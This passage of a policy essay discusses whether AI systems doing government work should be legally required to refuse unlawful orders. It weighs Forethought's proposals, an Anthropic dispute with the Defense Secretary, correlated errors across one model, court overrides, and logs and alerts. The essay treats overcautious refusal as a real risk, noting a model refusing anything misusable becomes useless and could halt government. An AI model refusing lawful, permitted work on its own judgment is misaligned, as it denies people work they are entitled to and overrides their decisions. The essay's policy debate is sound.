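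The best time to pass such a law is before anyone knows whom it will restrain. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support strong protections if they don't know who will hold power next. In the United States, it sees an opportunity to pass them through the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass in some form, although the president can still veto them.

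### Who may restrain an elected leader?

A more basic objection is that nobody elected the AI system or the company that built it. When Anthropic insisted on its limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Hall concedes that a request to streamline content moderation could describe ordinary administration or repression, and that the model often can't distinguish the two. If it refuses anything that could be misused, it becomes useless for legitimate government work, and a private company's judgment replaces that of elected officials.

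This objection is convincing against broad rules that a company writes alone, but much weaker against a statutory duty to refuse illegal orders. American officials already have legal protection when they refuse to break the law, and few people regard that as a veto over the voters. When AI takes over their work, dropping the protection would give the president a power he never had over his human staff.

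Unlike those officials, however, a single AI system would make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose each of 1,000 officials has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a lawful order for an unlawful one. About ten will refuse, and the rest will carry it out. If one AI model does all their work and has the same chance of error, there is a 1 percent chance that the whole government stops. Likewise, a model that wrongly accepts an unlawful order accepts it everywhere. Using different models in different agencies would help if they don't share the same flaws.

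This is a good reason to keep the list of refusals short and to let a judge overrule a refusal quickly. An elected government could then get a lawful order through within hours, although a president who has packed the court would also win his appeals. Notes, logs and alerts raise less of a legitimacy problem, because they only ensure that someone else knows what the leader has asked for and leave the decision with people who answer to voters.
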